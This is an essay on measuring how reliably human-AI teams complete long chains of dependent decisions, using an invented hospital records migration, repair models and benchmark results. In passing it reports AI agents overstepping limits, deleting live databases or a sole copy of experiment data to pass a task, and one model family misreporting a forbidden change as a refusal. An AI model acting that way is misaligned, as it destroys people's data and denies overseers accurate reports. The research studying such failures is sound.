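# Measuring the reliability of human-AI teams over long chains of decisions

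## Hybrid teams, decision chains and what counts as failure

A hybrid team is one or more people and one or more AI agents who share responsibility for a result. Such teams review contracts, repair software and survey scientific literature, and some of their projects involve hundreds of decisions. A decision chain is a sequence in which later decisions build on earlier ones, so a wrong choice near the start can spoil much of what follows. A hybrid team's reliability is how often it completes such a chain with an acceptable result. Engineers have methods for measuring the reliability of aircraft and reactors, and AI researchers have tests for agents working alone, but nobody has combined these into an accepted test for hybrid teams.

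### Agents and the teams they join

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) describes it as a loop. The agent takes in an observation, such as an error message or the contents of a file, and works out a next step from its goal and memory. It then carries out that step, usually with a software tool, and adds the outcome to the information it uses for the next one. Each step is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same agent may act differently the next time it faces the same situation. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which has no effect until someone uses it, an agent's wrong action can take effect immediately, for example by changing a database.

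The agent can also change between measurements, so a reliability figure describes only one configuration on one date. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that a provider may update the model, its safety rules or its access to tools, and that the agent's memory of earlier sessions may alter what it does.

Humans and AI agents "share responsibility" only in the sense that both help produce the result, and people remain accountable for it. Liu (2026) notes in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* that lawyers still answer for the advice, engineers for the software they release and authors for their claims.

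It is safer to define a hybrid team by its members, who include both people and AI, than by how well it performs. Separate terms can then describe any gain. Augmentation means that the team does better than its people working alone. Synergy is harder to reach, because the team has to do better than whichever of its people or its AI does best alone. Researchers often include the gain in the definition itself. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) repeats the established definition of hybrid intelligence, under which people and machines together achieve more than either could separately. That definition doesn't help anyone find out whether they do, and teams often do worse than their best member.

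A decision is collective when several members' judgments go into a single choice. Many decisions in a chain are not collective, because one member makes them alone, even though they affect the others. How the members divide the work determines where a mistake can go undetected.

The simplest arrangement has an agent propose and a person approve. Alenezi places a human gate of this kind in front of consequential or irreversible actions. A wrong proposal then takes effect only if the person misses it, so the measurer needs the person's catch rate, the share of existing mistakes that a check finds. The false alarm rate matters too: the share of correct decisions that the check wrongly flags or changes. (Somebody who rejects everything catches every mistake.)

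People and agents can also judge the same case independently and then combine their answers, as some groups do in medical diagnosis. The main concern here is error correlation, the degree to which two members are wrong on the same cases. If they are always wrong on the same cases, their combined answer is no more reliable than either member's alone.

If people and agents instead take different subtasks, perhaps nobody checks a decision after it is made, and the handoff becomes the weak point. Liu observes that agents lose context at handoffs and treat compressed summaries as authoritative.

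Finally, one person may supervise many agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes settings where a person reviews the output before it takes effect from settings where the output is the final action. A supervisor with twenty agents is nominally in the first setting, but any decision she has no time to review is in effect a final action.

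### Mistakes, failures and harm

A mistake is a single wrong decision or action within a chain, whether or not anyone later repairs it. A failure is an unacceptable result of the whole project, including serious harm done on the way to an accepted result. Often one occurs without the other. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted a company's live database. Each time, the data was recovered from a platform's rollback, a snapshot or a provider's backups, none of which the agent could reach. The deletions were mistakes, but whether the projects failed depends on how much harm the lost hours caused.

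The same authors then gave small language models access to several kinds of database, with tasks likely to lead to damage. On Apache Cassandra in its default setup, the agents destroyed or altered protected rows in 62 of 432 trials. A recovery drill run seconds later restored all of them, because Cassandra saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. On MySQL, the agents did such damage in 66 of 432 trials, and all of the losses were permanent. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, which withheld the log that a real MySQL server might have used to rebuild its data. Still, nearly equal rates of damage led to quite different rates of permanent loss, so both need to be measured.

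Accuracy and reliability also differ. Accuracy is the share of tasks that an agent gets right on average. Reliability concerns whether it gets them right every time, and a common measure of it is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. *DetourBench* (2026) reports that, on problems with one helpful sentence removed, the model deepseek-v3.2 succeeded in 38% of single runs but solved only 8% of problems in three runs out of three. The second figure would also have been 38% if the model had solved the same problems every time, and about 5% if each run had had an independent 38% chance of success. The actual result was close to the 5% expected from independent chance, so a user could not have learned from one success whether to expect another.

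From here on, reliability means how often the work succeeds, and safety means how bad the results are when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions and predictability of failure. But they leave safety out of their overall score, with good reason, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the rest of the time would still have an excellent average.

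For the same reason, a final pass or fail gives too little information. In an example from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an agent merged two files as requested and passed the test, but emptied one of the originals in the process. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) counts a run as compromised once a check verifies a prohibited effect, whatever else the agent completed. The definition of failure above gives prohibited effects the same precedence.

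### An invented project of 100 decisions

The running example is an invented project in which two people and four agents move a hospital's records to a new computer system. They have to make 100 dependent decisions, such as which old field corresponds to which new one, what to do with two records that seem to belong to the same patient, and when to switch off the old system. Each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong. Nobody repairs mistakes, and any mistake ruins the project.

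The project succeeds only if all 100 decisions are right, so its chance of success is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability p^n. Alenezi gives the example of 20 steps at 95% each, which comes to 36%.

The hypothetical team makes one mistake per project on average and is right 99% of the time, which would please most employers. But to finish nine projects in ten, it would have to cut its mistake rate from 1% to about 0.1%. If the rate rose to 2%, its chance of finishing a project would fall to 13%. A small error in measuring the mistake rate per decision therefore causes a large error in estimating the chance that a project succeeds.

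The sum also rests on four assumptions, and each of them stands for something that has to be measured.

Calculating a project's chance of success from the average mistake rate assumes that every step is equally likely to fail. If 99 of 100 decisions never go wrong and the remaining one always does, the average mistake rate is still 1%, but the project never succeeds. When steps are independent, uneven difficulty makes success less likely than the average suggests, so it is useful to identify the hard steps. The time an expert would need is one rough guide to a step's difficulty. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

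The calculation also treats mistakes as independent. Suppose half of all hospitals keep tidy records, on which the team makes no mistakes, and half keep messy ones, on which it errs 2% of the time. The average error rate is again 1%, but 57% of projects now succeed because the mistakes are concentrated in the messy half. Alenezi calls p^n an upper bound because real errors are often correlated and cascade. The hospital example shows that this is not true in general. Cascades don't lower the success rate in this calculation, because a project has already failed at its first mistake.

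Alenezi is right, though, that a rate measured on separate short tasks may overstate reliability over a long chain. The quantity to measure is the hazard, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If h₁ is the hazard at the first step, h₂ at the second and so on, and the first mistake is fatal, the chance of completing 100 steps is exactly (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h₁₀₀), even if the steps are not independent. But h₈₀ is the hazard for an agent that has already made 79 decisions, and a test that starts afresh with every task cannot measure it.

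If a check found half of the mistakes and someone fixed them immediately, the surviving error rate would be 0.5% and the project would succeed 61% of the time. That figure assumes repairs cause no new problems, but Trofimov and Novikov found in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) that agents recovering from an error sometimes place an order twice or delete a user's data. Researchers measure a team's real catch rate with seeded mistakes, which they plant on purpose to see how often the team finds or repairs them.

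The last assumption, that every mistake is fatal, is false for most work. If the project could still succeed after one mistake but not after two, its chance of success would be 74%. Even this is unrealistic, because it counts all mistakes equally, and a swapped blood group is much more serious than a misspelt ward name.

### Unit, standard and severity

The statement "1% of decisions are wrong" establishes little, so anyone measuring reliability must first define what counts as a decision, which is less obvious than it looks. Trofimov and Novikov describe shopping agents that bundle several actions into one block of code, which may fill the cart, record an address and then submit the order. An error in the last action doesn't undo the first two. The block could count as one decision or three, as long as p and n use the same unit. Combining a rate per block with the number of individual actions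 gives a meaningless result.

Using the whole project as the unit avoids the question and is closer to what the hospital cares about. However, a hospital may move its records only once in many years, so there are few projects to measure. For work with no natural end, such as running the new system after the move, a period of operation makes more sense as the unit. Rabanser and colleagues cite an example from aviation, a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A reliability figure is almost meaningless without its unit, since 99% per decision and 37% per project describe the same invented team.

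The standard of correctness also needs checking, even where an answer key exists. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because earlier auditors had found errors in the other 24. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a grader that recorded episodes as failures without grading them; correcting this raised one agent's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a case closer to the invented project, in which MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system for testing agents, confirms changes that it never carries out. Its designers disclosed this simplification in their paper, but an agent under test cannot detect it, and the test cannot show what state the agent would have left the records in.

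Lou and colleagues note that the outcomes of a team's work are often contestable and not simply right or wrong, so people have to judge them. The measurer can avoid part of this problem by writing down beforehand what the team may change. Experts who disagree about whether two hospital records belong to the same patient might still agree that no agent may merge them without a signature. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) attaches a list of authorised changes to each task, separate from the goal, and compares it with what the agent changed. The list is empty for ambiguous requests, because the agent should ask for clarification.

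Such a comparison should use the state of the database rather than the agent's report. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, found that one family of models made a forbidden change while reporting that it had refused.

Someone has to judge the rest, and judges can disagree. Trofimov and Novikov had two language models label 200 episodes for harmful actions. The models disagreed on 31 of them, about 15%, and the researchers settled those cases by checking the database state. Without that step, the labels would have been too inconsistent to measure a mistake rate of 1%.

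Severity is the hardest of these choices to defend, because any set of weights is partly arbitrary. Rabanser and colleagues give a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, take the worst in each task, and compute

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those violations)

An agent that commits a minor violation in 20% of its tasks scores 0.95, the same as an agent that commits a grave violation in 5%. A hospital would not consider them equal, which is a reason to also report grave violations separately.

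Another approach is to grade failures by whether they can be undone. The scale in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reserves its top grade for irreversible damage, system compromise or data loss, and rates risky but reversible actions as medium. Khurdi points out that some acts are irreversible because no tool can undo them, such as a deletion or a sent message. Others bypass an approval, and resetting the altered field afterwards does not supply the missing approval.

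A workable rule for the invented hospital might be that the project fails if any record is permanently lost or attached to the wrong patient when the old system shuts down, or if patient data reached an outsider at any point. The project would still count as a failure if the hospital later accepted the new system. A misspelt ward name would count as a mistake, not a failure. Other hospitals could reasonably choose a different rule, but they need to choose it before the first run, when nobody yet knows which rule would make the team look good.

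## How one mistake affects the rest of a run

Under p^n, the hypothetical hospital team succeeds only 37% of the time, because the formula assumes that the first mistake ruins the project. Real teams can often correct their mistakes. For example, a failed import or a nurse's call about a missing patient record may lead someone to fix a field that an agent matched wrongly three days earlier. Because the damage from a mistake depends on what happens after it, a model of a long project has to include repair.

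### Repair and irreversibility

In the simplest such model, the project is always either sound or wrong. When it is sound, the next decision makes it wrong with probability q, here 1%. When it is wrong, the team finds and repairs the fault with probability r at each decision. Suppose that r is 30%. If w is the chance that the project is wrong now, then the chance that it is wrong after the next decision is

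w′ = (1 − w)q + w(1 − r)

The first term is the chance of a new mistake, and the second is the chance that an old one remains uncorrected. Within about ten decisions, w settles at q/(q + r), which is 0.01/0.31. The invented project therefore ends wrong about 3% of the time instead of 63%, even though the team makes mistakes about as often as before.

A mistake in this model lasts a little over three decisions on average. Most of the remaining failures come from mistakes near the end, which the team has had no time to find. Ten more rounds of checking, with no new decisions, would cut the failure rate from 3% to about 0.1%. The result depends heavily on the repair rate, r. The project ends wrong 9% of the time when r is 10%, and 25% of the time when r is 3%.

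Some mistakes cannot be repaired. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a wrong assumption can stay in an agent's memory until the agent acts on it and changes an outside system in a way that no checkpoint can undo. Suppose 5% of the invented team's mistakes are irreparable, or one in every 2,000 decisions. The chance of at least one such mistake in 100 decisions is then 1 − 0.9995^100, or 4.9%. Including the repairable mistakes still present at the end, the chance of failure is about 8%.

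An average repair rate can also mislead. Suppose that half of the team's mistakes set off an error message, and the team repairs each of these with probability 60% per decision, but it never notices the other half. The average is still 30%, but the project now ends wrong 40% of the time. A mistake that nobody notices has the same effect on the result as an irreversible one. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) models separate recovery rates for malformed tool calls, which the software rejects, and for well-formed but wrong calls, which the software runs without an error message.

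| Assumption about the invented team's mistakes | Ends wrong after 100 decisions | Ends wrong after 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 30% chance of repair per decision | 3% | 3% |
| The same, but 5% of mistakes are irreversible | 8% | 41% |
| Half repaired at 60% per decision, half never noticed | 40% | 99% |

Anyone measuring a team's reliability over a long run therefore needs to know at least how often mistakes happen, how often each kind is repaired, and what share can't be undone. Tests that record only whether a run passed don't measure any of these. Rabanser and colleagues list how errors build up over long operation among the field's open questions.

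The little evidence on repair is discouraging. *SecondChance* (2026), which tests whether agents can correct errors already present in a run, traced 30 runs from a tool-use test state by state. In nine, the error became irreversible as soon as the agent took the wrong action, while in 14 it was still fixable when the run stopped. If the same share of the invented team's mistakes, 30%, were irreversible, its project would end wrong about 28% of the time. These runs are a reason not to assume that the irreversible share is small, though they are not a sample of ordinary work.

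Agents do not fix every mistake that can be fixed. On two of the benchmarks in *SecondChance*, twelve models faced mistakes that the researchers had shown to be repairable. When given a plan, the best model completed 54% of the repairs and six completed fewer than 10%. Without the plan, nine corrected nothing. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, later recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps, as judged by a larger model.

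One way to estimate the share of errors that are irreversible is to copy a run at the moment of the error and continue it with and without undoing the error. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) does this with a teacher model, using several copies for each condition and the same budget of steps. An error counts as recoverable if at least half of the copies succeed without the undo. It counts as irreversible but avoidable if at most a quarter succeed without the undo and at least half succeed with it. All other errors count as ambiguous. "Irreversible" here means that the teacher model rarely recovered, so a better model could change the label.

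The share also depends on where the agents work, as the different outcomes for the Cassandra and MySQL records showed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching checkpoints of an agent's context and its environment, so that the agent can return to an earlier state and still know what it tried. The paper reports higher success on long engineering assignments. Restoring a checkpoint cannot unsend an email, though, and a hospital would have to measure the share on its own systems.

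### What agents did after their first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens after a mistake. It covers 2,518 runs by agents built on models such as Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek: 1,851 computer-use tasks at a command line, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it changed something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path to a solution. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one occurred.

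Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. According to model judges that read their reasoning, they never noticed the first mistake in 38.5% of these runs. They kept acting without correcting it in 72.6%. Rahman and colleagues call this combination a failure signature, but all three parts occurred together in only 13.7% of the runs.

After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the computer-use tasks. The software agents overlooked their mistakes more often, but Rahman and colleagues credit their recovery to the environment, where a failing test exposes an error the agent missed. Within each domain, agents that noticed a mistake recovered about as often as agents that didn't (76% for both in software, and 18% compared with 16% in computer use). This suggests that a team should put more effort into tests that reject wrong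 work than into instructions telling agents to watch for errors.

The 30.5% covers everything an agent did up to the end of the run. It is therefore different from r in the repair model, which applies to each decision, even though the numbers are similar. A repair rate of 30% per decision would fix 97% of mistakes within ten decisions.

In the flawed runs of the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues released, an average of 10 steps remained after the first mistake in software and 22 in computer use. If agents had a constant chance of repairing the mistake at each of those steps, that chance would be roughly 12% in software and 1% in computer use. If no mistakes were irreversible, the invented project would end wrong 8% of the time at the software rate and 43% of the time at the computer-use rate. These estimates treat every solved task as a repaired mistake, so only the size of the gap between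 software and computer use deserves any trust.

The idea of a decisive first mistake doesn't fit every failure either. In 588 of the failed runs (43%), the annotators found no single step where things went wrong. A hospital team could likewise make 100 defensible decisions and end up with a system nobody can use. The repair model doesn't account for such failures, so anyone measuring reliability should count them separately.

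Agents sometimes caused harm in runs that solved the task. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find and passed its test, but the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Depending on which model judged the runs, between 3 and 14 of roughly 1,150 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action. That is about 0.3% to 1%, and even the lower rate may be too high for hospital records. The audit found 65 unsafe actions across all runs, and three quarters of them were irreversible. Over half occurred at steps that the annotators had marked as correct, and a keyword search missed 77%. Counting irreversible harm only among the labelled mistakes would therefore miss much of it.

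Rahman and colleagues released 1,423 of the annotated runs as TRAVERSE, a benchmark for models that check other models' work. They asked six large models to find the first mistake in each flawed run. The highest accuracy was 26.8% in software, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32.3% in computer use, by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 reached 63.2% in biology, but on only 38 flawed runs, which were also much shorter. In software, GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in 21.9% of cases and came within three steps in 48.7%. That may be good enough for a person who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

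Telling whether a run contains a mistake is easier than locating it, but the judges still made many errors. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the flawed software runs, but its precision was 61%, so it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the flawed runs and about 17% of the correct ones. Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on their labels, located mistakes better than the large judges. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, the success rate on a command-line benchmark reached 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6.

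The preprint is unfinished. It still contains placeholders, and its benchmark has 600 software runs, but the collection they supposedly come from has only 565. It describes its findings on recovery and its contrasts between domains as directional. The labels of first mistakes and the judges' poor results are better supported.

### Mistakes that follow mistakes

Mistakes in these runs came in clusters, whereas in the repair model each mistake is a single event. In software, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong.

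How much this matters depends on the rate it multiplies. If a is the chance of a mistake after a correct step and b the chance after a wrong one, the long-run share of wrong steps is

a / (a + 1 − b)

If the chance of a mistake is 1% after a correct step (a) and twelve times as high, or 12%, after a wrong one (b), then 1.1% of steps are wrong, hardly more than if every step had a 1% chance. If a is 5% and the ratio stays the same, b is 60% and 11% of steps are wrong. The measured rates imply that 4.8% of steps are wrong for software and 11.2% for computer use, close to the 4.3% and 10.9% in the step labels.

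The ratio alone is therefore a poor summary, and evaluators should report a and b separately. At the computer-use rates, each new mistake leads to 1.4 more on average, and each of those could permanently delete something. With the same ratio but a base rate of 1%, a new mistake leads to only 0.14 more.

Clusters of mistakes don't prove that one mistake causes the next. Suppose that nine runs in ten are easy, with 0.5% of steps wrong, that the tenth is hard, with 40% wrong, and that steps within each run are independent. Across all the runs, 36% of the steps after a wrong step are wrong, compared with 3.0% of those after a correct step. This twelvefold ratio is close to the one in software, even though no mistake has caused another. A difficult stretch within a run would also make mistakes cluster.

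What a team should do depends on which explanation is correct. If mistakes cause more mistakes, catching the first one early prevents the others. If hard cases cause them all, catching one early corrects only that one, and the team would do better to recognise hard cases and give them to whoever handles them best.

Researchers can plant mistakes to test whether an early mistake causes later ones or hard tasks cause both. They put a mistake into a random half of the runs and compare what follows with the other half. Hard tasks are equally common in both groups on average, so any difference in later mistakes comes from the planted one.

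In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a deliberately simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

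Accuracy at individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its running total, even if that total was already wrong, so carried-over errors alone don't explain the drop.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of wrong ones. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. A model that sees its own errors tends to make more, which the authors call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse after a faulty one. Hard cases cannot explain these declines, because the task was the same throughout.

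However, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that these models work out each turn from scratch, since their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers.

That may offer less protection in real work. A mistake in the adding task changes only the conversation, but a mistake in the hospital project also changes the records, which an agent still has to read even if it ignores its own past answers. This could be one reason for the clusters that Rahman and colleagues found among newer models, though their data cannot confirm it. Sinha and colleagues also read the annotations of failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They had no comparison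 runs without the early mistakes, so they could not tell whether those mistakes caused the failures.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a way to plant a mistake in an agent's action. Software intercepts the agent's first tool call and replaces one value with another that is valid but wrong, such as a different patient's identifier. The agent then receives the result of the altered call. A planted mistake may be easier to notice than a natural one, because the agent asked about one patient and got an answer about another. An agent that had confused the patients itself would get an answer that matched its request, so it would see nothing odd.

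Researchers can also work backwards from a mistake that occurred naturally. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, substitutes a different action and lets the same agent continue five times. Because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck, the method also replays the original action five times and subtracts that success rate from the rate with the substitute. *PivotOPD* (2026) adds a comparison that corrects a different, randomly chosen turn instead. If correcting the pivotal mistake helps more, the gain isn't due merely to receiving help.

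Such experiments need mistakes of different ages. An agent may easily fix an error from the previous step but miss the same error once ten later decisions depend on it. *ParaRecover* (2026) therefore separates errors confined to the latest round from errors that have spread over several rounds, and uses both natural and planted ones. In the invented hospital, the measurer could plant a wrong field match at decision 10 and check whether the team has repaired it by decisions 11, 20 and 50. If the repair rate falls as mistakes age, a model with one constant r will overestimate the chance that early mistakes get repaired.

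Fitting such a model to records of past runs is harder than planting mistakes, partly because the researcher knows when a planted mistake began. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* checks whether its estimates of severity and recovery are correlated, because a severe error that the agent repairs quickly can leave much the same record as a mild error that persists. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a similar chain of states to agents' records and warns that its results are meaningful only if the chain passes tests of fit.

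### Long runs and the claim of certain collapse

Sinha and colleagues also use p^n to show how much a small improvement in accuracy can achieve. Without repair, the run length at which success falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step run. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step run. When mistakes are already rare, halving the mistake rate roughly doubles the length of run an agent can complete with the same chance of success.

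In the study's longest runs, models could reason before answering and had to add many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step were equally hard and independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Adding up numbers from a list is far easier than moving hospital records, so this rate doesn't apply to real projects. But the runs show that language models don't necessarily break down after a few dozen dependent steps.

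Results are worse on more realistic tasks. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. They gradually lengthened the tasks by inserting necessary subtasks or joining several tasks together. Success rates stayed steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks.

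If the mistake rate were constant, the curve would fall most steeply at the start. A plateau followed by a drop suggests that the mistake rate rises with length. The shape could also come from how Wang and colleagues measured length, because they counted levels of extension, and one level may add more actions than another.

Wang and colleagues had a model classify the failures, and problems of planning and memory were prominent. In some cases, an agent ignored an early instruction that was still in its context. An agent can therefore become less reliable late in a run without having made an earlier mistake. The classification needs some caution because they compared the model's labels with a human's on only 40 runs, and two human annotators reached a kappa of just 0.61 with each other.

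In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) draws the more sweeping conclusion that success falls geometrically, as p^n implies, and that collapse over a long enough run is a "mathematical certainty". Mittal tested nine models on 10,664 runs of synthetic tasks. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, and none succeeded in more than a third of runs with sixteen.

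The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old by 2026, so their results are weak evidence about newer agents. Mittal's own data also fit the geometric law badly. GPT-4o-mini solved every four-link task but only 20% of the eight-link ones. Under a constant rate, it would have solved every eight-link task too. The rate was not constant within long runs either, where average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third.

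A more basic problem is that Mittal's projections don't match the reported mean reliability of 0.61 per step. Mittal projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100, but 0.61^8 is about 2% and 0.61^100 is practically zero. No single rate produces both projections, since 42% at 8 steps requires about 0.90 per step and 24% at 100 requires about 0.986. Perhaps Mittal projected each model and task separately and then averaged the results, in which case a few nearly perfect combinations would keep the average high. Either way, the published figures can't be used to predict how a given agent will do.

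Mittal also reports that shortening the agent's history made the decline steeper, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that it helped. The difference may come from the tasks. In the adding task, the latest total contains everything the model needs, so dropping old turns removes only past errors. Mittal suggests that shortening the history in his study also removed reasoning the agent still needed. A team that clears old mistakes from an agent's context therefore has to check that it keeps the information the agent still needs.

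The claim that long runs are certain to collapse follows from p^n only if nobody repairs any mistakes. If the hypothetical team repairs 30% of its outstanding mistakes at each decision, and every mistake can be undone, its project has about a 97% chance of being sound after 100 decisions and the same chance after 10,000.

A weaker form of the claim holds for irreversible mistakes. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a study of agents that learn by trial and error without resets, states the argument formally. If εₜ is the chance of an irreversible mistake at step t, the chance of having avoided one is the product of the terms (1 − εₜ) over all steps so far. The paper concludes that an agent which cannot rule out such mistakes will inevitably make one. This is true if the chance at each step stays above some fixed positive level, however low, but not if it shrinks fast enough, for instance by halving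 every hundred decisions.

Even if a run is certain to collapse eventually, the collapse may come too late to matter. If the invented team makes an irreversible mistake once in 2,000 decisions, it would have a 50% chance of having made one after 1,386 decisions. That is about twenty times the 69 decisions at which p^n gives a 50% chance of any mistake. Halving the share of mistakes that are irreversible would double the 1,386, while repairing the other mistakes faster would hardly change it.

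## Estimating an agent's reliability from repeated runs

These calculations need a failure rate, and the invented team's 1% is only an assumption. To measure a real rate, researchers give an agent many tasks, run each one several times and count the successes. The best-known figure from this method is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do.

### How METR computes a time horizon

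METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR turns runs on these tasks into a single number. METR first times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts in all, and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's human time. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, for instance because too few attempts succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

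The agent then attempts each task several times. Only success or failure counts, not how long the agent takes. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, t:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

This is a log-logistic curve, which looks like a falling S when the time axis is logarithmic. T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals T₅₀. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is T₅₀ × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and about a tenth when β is 0.6.

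An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. METR uses the 50% level because it is the easiest to estimate well, as Ord (2025) notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, though METR knows that much useful work needs a success rate of 99% or more. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ widely in what they do reliably.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the curve to METR's public runs. The table shows the five models with the longest 50% horizons in that analysis. The 80% and 99% horizons follow from the fitted slopes.

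| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17 hours | 129 minutes | 63 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours | 68 minutes | 20 seconds |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8 hours | 63 minutes | 37 seconds |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 6 hours | 68 minutes | 99 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours | 52 minutes | 57 seconds |

Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but the same 80% horizon. Suppose each of the invented project's 100 decisions would take a skilled person six minutes, for a total of ten hours. If hospital records were like METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 working alone would complete the project about half the time. To succeed nine times in ten, it would have to stop after about 18 minutes' worth of a skilled person's work, or three decisions.

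The last column is not reliable enough to plan a project around. It extends a fitted curve to a region where almost every run succeeds, and a different curve with the same 50% horizon can give very different values there. The slopes are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which gives each agent its own slope, with a version that uses one slope for all of them. The shared slope predicted held-out tasks better on 11 of 12 scores, so some of the differences between the agents' slopes are probably noise.

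Even the 50% values are rough. METR's own estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures to show where its limit lies. METR also estimated GPT-5.2's horizon at half that of Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Zhao's fit puts GPT-5.2 well above Claude Opus 4.6. Because two reasonable analyses of METR's tests rank the leading models differently, buyers shouldn't use horizons to choose between them.

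### Limits of the task suite

The time a task takes a person predicts its difficulty well across METR's suite as a whole, but not in every part of the suite. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The longest tasks take a person about 30 hours. Beyond that, nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising with the logarithm of human time, so a horizon of several weeks would be a guess.

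They also found that METR's published horizons match a general score of ability almost perfectly once that score is converted to the same scale. The ranking of models over the years may therefore be more reliable than the number of minutes attached to each one, but someone deciding how much work to hand over needs the minutes.

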